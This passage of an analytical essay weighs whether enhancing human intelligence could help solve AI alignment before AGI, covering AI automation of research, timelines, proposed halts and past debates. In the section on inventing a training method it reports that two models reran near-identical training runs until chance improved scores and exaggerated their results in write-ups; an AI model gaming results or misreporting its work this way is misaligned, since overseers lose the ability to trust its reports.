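AI's share looks much larger or smaller by other measures. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Yet METR found that progress had only doubled. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding adds little if other work is the bottleneck, though not all of his colleagues agree. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, research could at most double in speed. Researchers could use the extra code to test more ideas,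 but the ideas wouldn't be any better.

This only partly supports Benson-Tilsen's second reason for doubting that AGI is close. The pace of progress would also not have doubled if AI had sped up nothing that matters.

#### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of whether AI can have a good research idea and carry it out. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. The standard was a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

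On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated what they had done. Humans would have to check every result, which is another way they could remain a bottleneck.

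Newer models had probably read the paper during training but still did not fully match the original result. They had trouble both inventing a good idea and carrying one out.

This test is hard because it compares each model's attempt with a human method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail too. It also covers only one invention. But if AI could already replace researchers, it should have come closer than 15%.

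#### Longer tasks

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, time horizons doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

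A project that takes one person three months is about 500 hours of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 16 hours is the longest time horizon that the earlier tasks could measure reliably. Suppose the best models are now at that level, completing half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. At the original rate, going from 16 hours to 500 would take five doublings, or about 20 months, so models would complete half of three-month projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues report a similar extrapolation, in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by about the same time.

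Both extrapolations are less informative about messy work. METR explains that its tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. It also says its human testers knew little about each project beforehand, so a 16-hour task in the test might take an experienced employee much less time.

AI did worse on tasks where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

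Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people for philosophy and research judgement. In late 2026, the bottleneck case seems closer to the truth for that work, and the replacement case seems closer for coding. But a child conceived in 2027 won't contribute to research until about 2047, and AI's weaknesses in 2026 are poor evidence of what it will be unable to do by then.

#### After full automation

Chan and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI did all AI research. They use r, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast the AI workforce improves itself with how fast new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

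A year's worth of progress would then take about five weeks. If full automation came in 2028, a child conceived in 2027 would still be a toddler when progress reached that speed.

The need to test ideas might also limit an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Long training runs could be another limit, since some take three months or more.

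Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Raising a million random people by 3 SD would put about 22,750 of them above +5 SD. To match two million top researchers, each of those 22,750 people would have to do the work of nearly 90. That might be possible on a threshold problem, but only if the AI systems could not solve it.

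### Halting AI to make time

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhancement to arrive before powerful AI if AI development continues, so their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Countries would put advanced chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor, with a low limit on unmonitored chips, perhaps eight of the best from 2024. Governments would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build, and would enforce the rules on countries that refused, by force if necessary. During the ban, people could work on enhancement, and the enhanced people might find a way to build AI safely.

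A halt would reduce the hazard rate and stop AI from taking over more of the research. But if an embryo method needs 10 years of development and 20 years for the children to grow up, the halt has to last 30 years. A treaty with a 2% chance of failing each year has a 55% chance of lasting that long. To have a 90% chance, the annual risk of failure would have to be about 0.35%, or one in 285. If an adult method needed 15 years, the annual risk could be twice as high for the same chance of success.

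#### Waits of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a much smaller delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He instead proposes a law that would require companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

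Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company also postponed its next model by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

None of these waits comes close to the time that enhancement needs. A delay of twenty years would take 81 waits of 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is far too short and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six of the waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 12 and 18 months.

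A fixed wait has more effect when progress is faster. If a new generation took six months, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine. If it took five weeks, the same wait would stretch it to about 18 weeks, making progress less than a third as fast. This could prevent the most extreme speeds, but it would still gain only months.

Amodei isn't trying to make time for enhancement, so this comparison doesn't show that his plan would fail at its own aims. A few months can be useful for testing a model or moving people to safety work. Constantin reports that over 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety, and no enhancement programme could supply 100 trained researchers that quickly.

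A halt of several decades would also need much wider agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that even a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to agree. A small enhanced group can't bring about the halt that would make it useful, because it won't exist yet when governments have to decide on one.

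#### What Yudkowsky thought in 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky also expected AI to come first, but he drew a different conclusion. At the start of his career he had considered working on either AI or human enhancement, and he chose AI mainly because he did not think powerful enhancement would arrive in time to affect AI's development. He expected regulators to block human experiments, and he pointed out that even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

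He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and argued that it would be easier to build the aeroplane from scratch. Uploading a person and then improving the upload seemed to him especially unlikely to come first, because anyone who understood brains well enough to do that would probably already know enough to build an AI.

He therefore rejected leaving the safety problem to enhanced people. Working on safe AI in the meantime would do no harm if enhancement turned out to be easier than AI, but waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier. He said he would be "pleasantly surprised" if enhanced people built a safe AI first.

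His later proposal is consistent with his earlier forecast, since he wants a halt because AI would otherwise arrive first. His view of what people can do about it changed more. In 2008 he hoped that a small group could solve the safety problem, and he thought that halting a technology tended to require everyone to agree, which was impossible. By 2025 he thought that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, so a halt seemed to him the better chance, even if it would be very difficult.

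Benson-Tilsen also supports a halt, but he asks how people would use the time. If nobody had started work on enhancement before the halt, researchers would spend its early years on laboratory work they could have done already. For a plan that depends on enhanced people, having the method ready a year earlier helps as much as extending the halt by a year. Enhancement research can also begin without a treaty.

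## Whether the added ability would raise or lower the danger from AI

Even if enhanced researchers arrived in time to matter, they might increase the danger from AI. Someone able to work out how to make AI safe could probably also make it more powerful, and companies pay very well for that.

### The debate from 2009 to 2013

*Cascio in The Atlantic, more on cognitive enhancement as existential risk mitigation* (Roko, 2009) defended a proposal posted three days earlier on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Roko wanted to make human extinction less likely by raising the intelligence of a large part of the population, perhaps with drugs, better nutrition or magnetic stimulation of the brain. The proposal included only methods that very many people could use.

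Critics replied that more capable people are also better at dangerous research. One thought the worst risks come from fairly intelligent people who mean well, so more of them would add to the danger. Others expected clever people to get better at defending whatever they already believed.

Roko answered that countries with higher average test scores have more atheists and better government, and that more able people avoid some common reasoning errors. These correlations are weak support, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. A commenter pointed out that good government may produce good schools, which in turn raise scores. Roko also cited the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, but they found that many reasoning errors have little to do with ability.

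In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that people below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a friendly AI. Humans seemed to him barely able to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and he thought it would be surprising if a friendly one took no more ability. If so, the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident is low for people who can't build one at all, rises as they become able to, and falls again once they are able enough to build AI safely.

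Wei Dai therefore suggested producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay serious AI work until they had grown up. Suppose, for example, that building a dangerous AI takes ability 3 standard deviations above average, and building a safe one takes 5. Raising a random million people by 3 standard deviations would increase the number of people in the world above the first threshold by less than 5%, but would increase the number above the second more than tenfold.

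The case for enhancement is weaker than it looks because most of the 11 million people already above +3 don't work on AI. For every enhanced person above +5, another 21 would be between +3 and +5, able to build only the dangerous kind of AI. If all the enhanced people went into AI, the first noticeable result might be dangerous AI built by the larger group.

One commenter doubted that the thresholds differ much, because knowledge accumulates. People no cleverer than the inventors of the windmill might have built a space shuttle, given enough time and a habit of doing science. Wei Dai's argument is more convincing over a few decades than over centuries. Another commenter asked for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would be even twice as likely to make the first AGI a friendly one. The person who replied gave none, but predicted that such people would notice if the risk was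 unacceptable and look for a less direct route.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was less hopeful about enhancement. He doubted the scenario in which people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI by trial and error but a friendly one would take a large team with IQs above 200. He thought people at 130 to 170 could build a friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't in a race. If they failed, he expected it would be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either keeps improving above an IQ of about 140.

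His biggest worry was that enhancement would spread and speed up science and economic growth in general. He leaned towards thinking that a world with slower growth has a better chance of getting AI right. This worry hardly applies if only one person in ten thousand is enhanced, because so few people would have almost no effect on growth. His doubt about philosophical skill is more serious for a small programme, because improving that skill would be much of its purpose.

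### The reversal test

In his 2025 essay *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, made the fullest case that enhancement would reduce the danger. He then listed every reason he could think of why enhancement might backfire in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause. Both essays rest on his view that AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first.

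Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised for people who object to raising some trait. Under the test, objectors consider whether lowering the trait would be better. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is about the best one. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI and that the present level is unlikely to be the best, so more intelligence would probably help.

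Lower intelligence might reduce the danger from AI, because a less able world would probably take longer to build AGI. If Wei Dai is right that the danger first rises and then falls as intelligence increases, and humanity is still on the rising part of that curve, a small loss of intelligence would make people safer. A small gain would put them in more danger, and a gain would have to be large to make them safer.

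Someone could also pass the test by giving a reason why the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen himself suggests that society has adapted to people as they are. In 2009 a commenter imagined everyone becoming truthful overnight and expected chaos, because so many rules and customs allow for some lying. A sudden change in everybody's intelligence could cause similar trouble. One enhanced person in ten thousand would disrupt much less, though regulators might be especially bad at dealing with people unlike any they had met.

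### Which work gains most from new ideas

Benson-Tilsen thinks that building an AI that causes great harm takes much less understanding than building one that turns out well. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. On this view, a larger supply of good ideas should help good outcomes more than bad ones.

He adds that some problems allow only one attempt. If the first badly designed AGI kills everyone, nobody learns from the mistake, so people have to work out the answer in advance. Someone who only wants a powerful AI can fail a hundred times and learn each time. Deep thinking therefore helps the careful side more, at least if early failures are either harmless or fatal. If AI causes a series of serious but survivable accidents, ordinary researchers can learn from those, and exceptional insight matters less.

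But some capabilities research is also short of ideas. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which scale up methods that already work, from blue-sky research into new kinds of AI. A large training run is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, but inspectors can find the data centre it runs in. Blue-sky research brings AGI closer in the long run, and it needs only ordinary computers and people to talk to. Governments would struggle to define it, let alone stop it.

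Suppose again that enhanced people have ideas ten times as fast but are no faster at anything else. The table shows how much faster each kind of work would go if they did all of it. The shares of time are guesses.

| Kind of work | Share of time that goes on ideas | Speed after enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky capabilities research | 90% | 5.3 times |
| Alignment research, if it mostly lacks ideas | 90% | 5.3 times |
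| Alignment research, if it also takes much patience and checking | 50% | 1.8 times |
| Large training runs | 30% | 1.4 times |
| Getting AI regulation passed | 10% | 1.1 times |

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect the lower figure for alignment. Capabilities researchers can test their ideas on today's systems, but he thinks the most important alignment problems will mostly appear only in an actual AGI. A new training method can be combined with many others, while a discovery in alignment often just rules out a type of solution. Alignment researchers have to understand most of these constraints before they can look in the right place, which makes it hard to divide the work among many people. They also need humility and the patience to find flaws in their own ideas, which IQ predicts poorly.

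He concludes that many people who are somewhat more able would help capabilities research more, whereas alignment would gain most from a few who are extremely able. This is an argument for strong enhancement over weak enhancement, but it doesn't make strong enhancement safe, since blue-sky research would also gain a lot from extremely able people.

The bottom row of the table is also a problem. If AI research goes five times as fast and regulation only 10% faster, researchers might outrun the regulators altogether, as tax evaders and media pirates sometimes do. Benson-Tilsen expects a soft threshold beyond which regulators can no longer stop dangerous work at all.

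#### Why equal speed-ups may not help

Suppose that, without enhancement, companies would build AGI in 20 years and researchers would solve alignment in 30. If enhancement doubled the speed of both efforts, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the alignment solution in 15. The solution would still come after AGI, and people would have ten fewer years before AGI arrived. Alignment research would finish first only if its speedup factor were more than 1.5 times that of capabilities research. If capabilities research doubled in speed, alignment research would have to more than triple.

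Rivals could also respond by racing. Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI companies might speed up because they fear enhanced people would replace them or find a way to stop them, and that governments might speed up too if another country had enhanced people and didn't share the method.

### Would abler people see the danger?

Benson-Tilsen expects very able AI researchers to grasp immediately what an AGI could do, much as someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight can look at the first thousand cases of an epidemic and know roughly how soon to worry. He expects these researchers to stop working toward AGI, because hardly any of them want to die. Able people can deceive themselves, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, which happens when people understand it well.

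He also expects an effect on morale. A researcher who builds AI can now dismiss a warning from someone who knows less about the technology. That would be harder if many people were obviously cleverer and better informed, and almost all of them said that nobody should build AGI. Even a small group might have this effect if its members agreed. If they disagreed, each side could cite the members who supported it, and if most of the group favoured building AGI, they might persuade everyone else to let them.

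A commenter on the second essay gave the most awkward evidence against this. About 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and after years of public warnings almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. The commenter concluded that strategic judgement improves surprisingly little with intelligence. (A reply pointed out that test-makers set the IQ scale using people from rich countries, so 11 million is probably too high. The commenter's revised estimates ran from 1 million to 7.5 million.)

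The small number is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost nobody at any level of ability works on AI risk. If half of the 1,000 alignment researchers guessed at earlier are above 145, then one in 22,000 people above 145 works on alignment, compared with one in 16 million people below it. People above 145 would then be more than 700 times as likely to work on alignment. But if half of the 10,000 frontier AI researchers are also above 145, people above 145 would be more likely to do frontier research by about the same factor. They would therefore seem far more likely than others to work on AI, but those who do would be no more likely to choose alignment over frontier research.

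Benson-Tilsen suspects that very able people may even be drawn to AGI research, because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles, and someone can do a good deal of it alone. He also suspects that bullying, bad schooling and a lack of similar friends push some very able children towards big solitary projects, though he says the share could be 4% or 40%. If they had more children like themselves around, they might prefer doing science with other people to building a machine that does it, but a programme spread thinly around the world would leave them as isolated as before.

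### Would plentiful talent make AGI less tempting?

People often justify AGI by what it might bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, cheap energy and better entertainment. Benson-Tilsen argues that there would be less reason to risk building AGI if millions of human geniuses were already providing these. A richer society would also have more time and money to oversee AI research, and perhaps more patience. In 2011, a commenter on Wei Dai's post similarly suggested that a group of people with IQs of 250 might achieve most of what people want from a superintelligence, or at least let humanity develop one slowly.

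This seems the weakest of the arguments for a small group, because it depends on abundance. The 22,750 people whom a 3 SD method would put above +5 SD might cure some diseases, but they couldn't do the office work of eight billion people. Companies also want AI because it is cheap and easy to copy, and neither is true of a human genius.

The money in AI works against safety. Benson-Tilsen notes that AI companies have large budgets and high status, so they would probably be better than anyone else at finding and hiring enhanced people. People already keep joining these companies despite common warnings about AI, and enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and be offered the same salaries. A company hiring only five exceptional graduates could easily outbid most charities and universities.

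Benson-Tilsen's reply to most of these objections is that if society turns able people into a danger, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it probably takes more brainpower too. He also doubts the sincerity of people who believe this about society but don't spend their time trying to fix it. His first point may be true in the long run, but we still wouldn't know what the first few thousand enhanced people would do. His doubt about sincerity seems unfair, since someone can sincerely believe in a problem and still work on another one.

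### When enhancement helps on balance

The arguments can be put together in one condition. Let s be the share of enhanced people's AI work that goes into alignment research, so that 1 − s goes into capabilities research. Let b be the benefit from a unit of alignment work and h the harm from a unit of capabilities work. Enhancement reduces the danger if:

s × b > (1 − s) × h

The two sides are equal when s is h/(b + h). Enhanced people who become surgeons or poets don't affect the result.

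Suppose 800 enhanced people go into AI, and a unit of alignment work does four times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm. The good and harm balance if 20% of them, or 160 people, work on alignment and the rest work on capabilities.

- If 240 of the 800 (30%) choose alignment, the benefit is 960 and the harm is 560, a net gain of 400.
- If only 80 (10%) choose alignment, the benefit is 320 and the harm is 720, a net loss of 400.

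The groups are equally large and equally able. The career choices of 160 people turn the gain into a loss of the same size.

If enhanced people divided themselves between the two fields as the 11,000 researchers in the earlier guess do, s would be 9%, and enhancement would help only if b was more than ten times h. That could be true, because a newcomer makes more difference in a small field. With 1,100 enhanced people, 100 would join alignment and 1,000 would join frontier AI, so each field would grow by 10%. Whether enhancement helps then depends on whether it is good to speed up both fields by the same percentage. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is bad if alignment is losing the race with frontier AI. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, or advanced AI to be safe by default, would put h much lower and could conclude that it is good.

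#### What changes the benefit and the harm

Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment research speeds up the arrival of catastrophic abilities, even though the researchers mean well. If each unit of alignment work did half as much harm as a unit of capabilities work, b would fall from 4 to 3.5 and the break-even share would rise only from 20% to 22%. But if b started at 1, it would fall to 0.5 and the break-even share would rise from 50% to 67%.

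Someone discussing Wei Dai's post suggested that safety researchers could avoid this by working on topics that are useless for building an unfriendly AI, such as the nature of morality, rather than topics such as decision theory. The person also considered doing the risky work in secret, but doubted that researchers could keep secrets well enough.

The benefit also depends on how strong the enhancement is. If only people above some level of ability can make progress on alignment, enhancing someone who stays below that level has no benefit. An enhancement too weak to lift anyone above it would then do harm if any of the recipients went into capabilities research. The harm is smaller if enhanced recruits only displace other very able people from a fixed number of jobs.

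Both the benefit and the harm shrink if enhanced people arrive after AI does most research, which is the objection a commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* raised. The harm from racing may not shrink, because racing could begin before any enhanced person had done any work. In the case above with a net gain of 400, rivals would cancel the gain if news of the programme led them to do 400 extra units of capabilities work. That damage could occur up to 20 years before the first enhanced child could publish anything on alignment.

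### Who gets to use it

The share s depends heavily on who has access. The table compares three groups of 1,000 enhanced AI researchers, with h = 1 and two values of b. The share for general access is set to the present balance between the fields, and the others are guesses.

| Who has access | Share in alignment | Net effect if b is 4 | Net effect if b is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful team | 90% | +3,500 | +17,900 |
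| Everyone, with careers as now | 9% | −550 | +890 |
| A group that wants to build AGI first | 2% | −900 | −580 |

In both columns, a careful team helps and a reckless group does harm. With general access, the result depends on how useful alignment work is, and nobody knows that well enough to say which column is more accurate.

#### A careful team

Restricting enhancement to people who work on safety looks like the best option in the table, but also the least practical. Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to keep a powerful method secret. He could imagine the restriction working if the method had a drawback, such as a 10% chance of causing cancer, because people devoted to safety might accept the risk while most AI researchers refused.

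Secrecy would also have to last. An embryo programme with a 10% chance of leaking each year would have a 12% chance of staying secret for the 20 years the children need to grow up. Such a programme could also choose only the parents, and the children might have no interest in alignment. One commenter on Wei Dai's post said that motivating very able people to reduce the danger is "itself an alignment problem".

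Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement doesn't depend on restricting access. He thinks anyone who finds an effective method has a strong moral duty to share it, though not necessarily immediately, and that withholding it would cause justified conflict. Clinics already sell embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, so he expects the public to demand equal access to later methods. He also treats general access as the stricter test, because the case for enhancement is stronger if it helps even when anyone can use it.

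Even a well-meaning, close community of enhanced people could fail as a group. Besides sharing blind spots, its members might stop checking each other's reasoning, and both they and outsiders might trust their judgment too much. An AI company could also recruit the whole community, starting with a few of its most admired members.

#### Capture by a group with other aims

Benson-Tilsen wants wide access to enhancement partly because a deviant minority might take control of it, or its first users might become such a minority. A government that forces people to use enhancement might also force them to do AI research. A government that ignores an international rule against enhancement would probably ignore rules against AGI as well.

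Such a group would be hard to stop because the people trying to regulate it would be less able than its members. The regulators might not understand the group's work or notice when someone lied to them. For a group like this, greater ability mostly increases h, so a stronger enhancement makes matters worse.

#### General access

Benson-Tilsen mainly hopes that general access would help the majority control the few who misbehave. He says society usually works this way, and that if everyone gets better at solving problems, the majority also gets better at enforcing its rules. In 2009 a commenter on Roko's proposal said that the worst disasters people have caused deliberately, such as genocides, mostly came from whole societies going wrong rather than from small groups breaking the rules. A more capable population might be better at preventing them.

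That hope depends on many people using the enhancement, and for decades they probably wouldn't. If about 1% of births involved embryo screening, as the earlier survey figures suggest, enhanced people would still be a minority even if everyone had access. A legal right to use the method would change who could join that minority, but the majority who are supposed to control it would be no abler than before.

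The minority would also be self-selected. Benson-Tilsen expects early users to be unusually willing to ignore reasons for caution, so they may be overconfident, hostile to regulation and optimistic about technology. Parents with these traits might pass them on, or raise their children to serve a cause. General access with low adoption could therefore produce a lower s than a random group would, and the middle row of the table would then be too favourable.

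### Whether enhancement would change people's values

Enhancement could also alter what people care about, which would change s without changing their ability. Benson-Tilsen compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. If he is right that developers can increase only what they can measure, they will increase IQ first, because nobody has a good test of wisdom.

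The method of enhancement could itself change people's values. In the 2009 debate, one commenter argued that the brain isn't designed for upgrades, so it is hard to raise intelligence without damaging some values. Another replied that a gain of one standard deviation doesn't turn anyone into an alien. A third expected even 10 IQ points to change people's values a good deal, probably for the better. The column on the Oxford Martin School's website describes a decline in war while IQ scores rose, which is mildly reassuring about small gains. But those gains were spread across whole populations over several generations, and nobody has observed the effects of a sudden 50-point gain on a child.

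Other people's reactions to enhancement could matter as much as its biological effects. If enhancement is controversial, enhanced children may face persecution and grow up with little loyalty to everyone else. If people admire them too much, the children may conclude that ordinary rules and advice don't apply to them. Always being the cleverest person present would also prepare them poorly for a problem that may be too hard for anyone. Benson-Tilsen worries that unenhanced people could lose faith in their own influence over the future and stop pressing for AI regulation.

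Wei Dai thought a failure of enhancement would be better than a failure of AI, because enhanced humans who went wrong would probably still leave a future partly shaped by human values. That seems right for a gain of a few standard deviations, since people at that level would still have human parents, friends and bodies. His argument is less comforting if the enhanced people then build an unfriendly AI, because the AI's values would shape the future.

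Moral enhancement might counteract a bad change in values, if anyone knew how to do it. Upbringing is more practical, and Benson-Tilsen's critics and supporters could probably agree that enhanced children need friends of similar ability and adults who take them seriously. A cautious programme could also start with modest gains and wait about 20 years to see how the first children turned out. But one commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay guessed that reaching even 20 or 30 points this way would take two generations, or about 50 years.

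## Four cases worked from start to finish

The cases in this section are a small gain for a few million children, a smaller one for 500 researchers, a very large one for 10,000 children, and three IQ points for everyone.

### Shared assumptions

As before, there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 10,000 frontier AI researchers. Their median ability is +3 SD (an IQ of 145), with a spread of 0.5 SD. About 250 of them would then be above +4 SD, roughly one in a thousand of all the people in the world above that level. Each extra SD triples a person's output, and a unit of alignment work does four times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm. Anyone above +4 SD counts as an exceptional thinker, because with a cutoff of +5 SD the case of the 500 researchers would add almost nobody.

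The hazard rate for AGI comes from three forecasts made in 2026:

- Slow, about 2% a year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. That is roughly a 40% chance by 2050.
- Middle, about 9% a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.
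- Fast, about 45% a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%, if nobody deliberately slows down.

The forecasts use different definitions of AGI. Metaculus's definition, for example, includes robotics, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict. The slow forecast probably deserves the least weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so. But a constant 45% is too high for later years, because if AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, the people who expected it in 2027 were probably wrong about something.

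The human share of research is harder to predict. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which implies a human share of 59%, close to the earlier estimate of 60%. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The cases rest on a guess that, if AGI still hasn't arrived, the human share falls to 30% by 2029, 20% by 2036 and 10% by 2047. Lifland and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

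### Embryo selection in 1% of births

Suppose that from 2027 the parents of 1% of the world's babies use embryo selection, the children gain 0.5 SD (7.5 IQ points), and nobody halts AI development. Could these children help solve alignment before AGI arrives?

The gain is about what choosing the best of ten embryos with the strongest score of 2026 would give, before any losses. It may be optimistic, because people often have children with partners like themselves. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that this can make siblings genetically more alike, so there is less difference between embryos to select on. The adoption figure is also optimistic, since it means 1.3 million births a year.

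Ten years of births would add about 2,650 people above +4 SD. If one in a thousand of them went into AI, the field would gain three people, probably none of them in alignment. Improving the researchers below +4 SD would do little more. By 2057 the people born in those ten years would make up about a quarter of the workforce, and 1% of them would each produce 73% more than they otherwise would, which would raise human research output by 0.2%. If AI did 90% of the research and could replace people, total output would rise by 0.02%.

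The oldest children would start work in about 2047. The chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 67% on the slow forecast, 15% on the middle one and practically zero on the fast one. Weighting the three equally gives 27%, about four fifths of which comes from the slow forecast.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations. That seems reasonable for society as a whole, but the effect on AI would be too small and would probably come too late. Under the slow forecast, it would come in time but still be too small.

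### A treatment for half of the alignment researchers

Suppose that within three years 500 of the 1,000 alignment researchers use a method for adults that adds 0.3 SD, or 4.5 IQ points. Each of them would produce 39% more, so the field's human output would rise by almost 20%, as if 195 more researchers had joined. Technical AI safety grew by about a fifth a year up to 2025, so this gain equals about one year of ordinary growth.

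Only 29 more researchers would be above +4 SD, and almost nobody would cross +5 SD. The treatment would hardly help if alignment needs an idea that only someone at +5 SD could have, but a 20% increase in human output would be useful if alignment needs a great deal of careful work. Assuming people contribute 30% of alignment output, the total would rise by 6% if AI can do the same work as people, and by up to 20% if human judgement is the bottleneck.

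The timing is much better than for embryos. The chance that AGI won't arrive within three years is 94%, 75% or 17%, depending on the forecast. Some researchers would benefit sooner than that.

The pill makes AI safer as long as mostly alignment researchers take it, but it would help frontier AI researchers just as much. If 2,000 of the 10,000 frontier researchers also took it, the extra harm would cancel the benefit.

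The biggest doubt is whether the method will exist. Gwern's hopeful guess for creatine was 3 points, and testing a new treatment could easily use up the three years. The benefit in this case is therefore modest and unlikely to happen.

### Ten thousand children and a thirty-year halt

A gain of 4 SD is 60 IQ points. Achieving it with the strongest score of 2026 would mean raising that score by almost 9 of its own SDs, to about twice as far above average as the tall basketball player's score for height. If this worked on 10,000 children with average parents, half would be above +4 SD.

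| Level | Enhanced children above it | Other people above it |
|---|---|---|
| +4 SD | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| +5 SD | 1,590 | 2,350 |
| +6 SD | 230 | 8 |
| +7 SD | 14 | 0.01 |

The programme would add only 2% to the number of people above +4, but it would add almost 30 times as many people above +6 as there are now. Its value therefore depends on whether some problems need people above +5 or +6.

Suppose the programme's schools and mentors encourage work on AI alignment, so that one in ten of the children goes into AI and half of those choose alignment. Both shares are far higher than today's. The 500 who chose alignment would each do the work of nearly five present researchers, so the field's human output would more than triple.

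Intelligence alone may not be enough, however. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic methods says that wisdom, philosophical insight and persistence are probably even harder to raise than intelligence, so if the work needs them, they would have to arise by chance. If the work needs someone above +5 in intelligence and at least +2 in philosophical skill, and the two traits are unrelated, 36 of the 10,000 children would qualify, and about two of those would work on alignment given the career choices above.

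#### Whether thirty years is long enough

If the laboratory work takes 5 to 15 years and the children need another 20, they would start work between year 25 and year 35. That gives them an even chance of starting before the halt ends. If AI development then resumed and the yearly chance of AGI returned to its old level, they would have a 98%, 90% or 66% chance of starting before AGI, but only an 82%, 40% or 1% chance of getting ten years of work done before it.

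Enhanced people might not need to solve alignment in that time. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they could also work out how to keep a stronger ban in force, and a few years might be enough to make the case for extending the halt.

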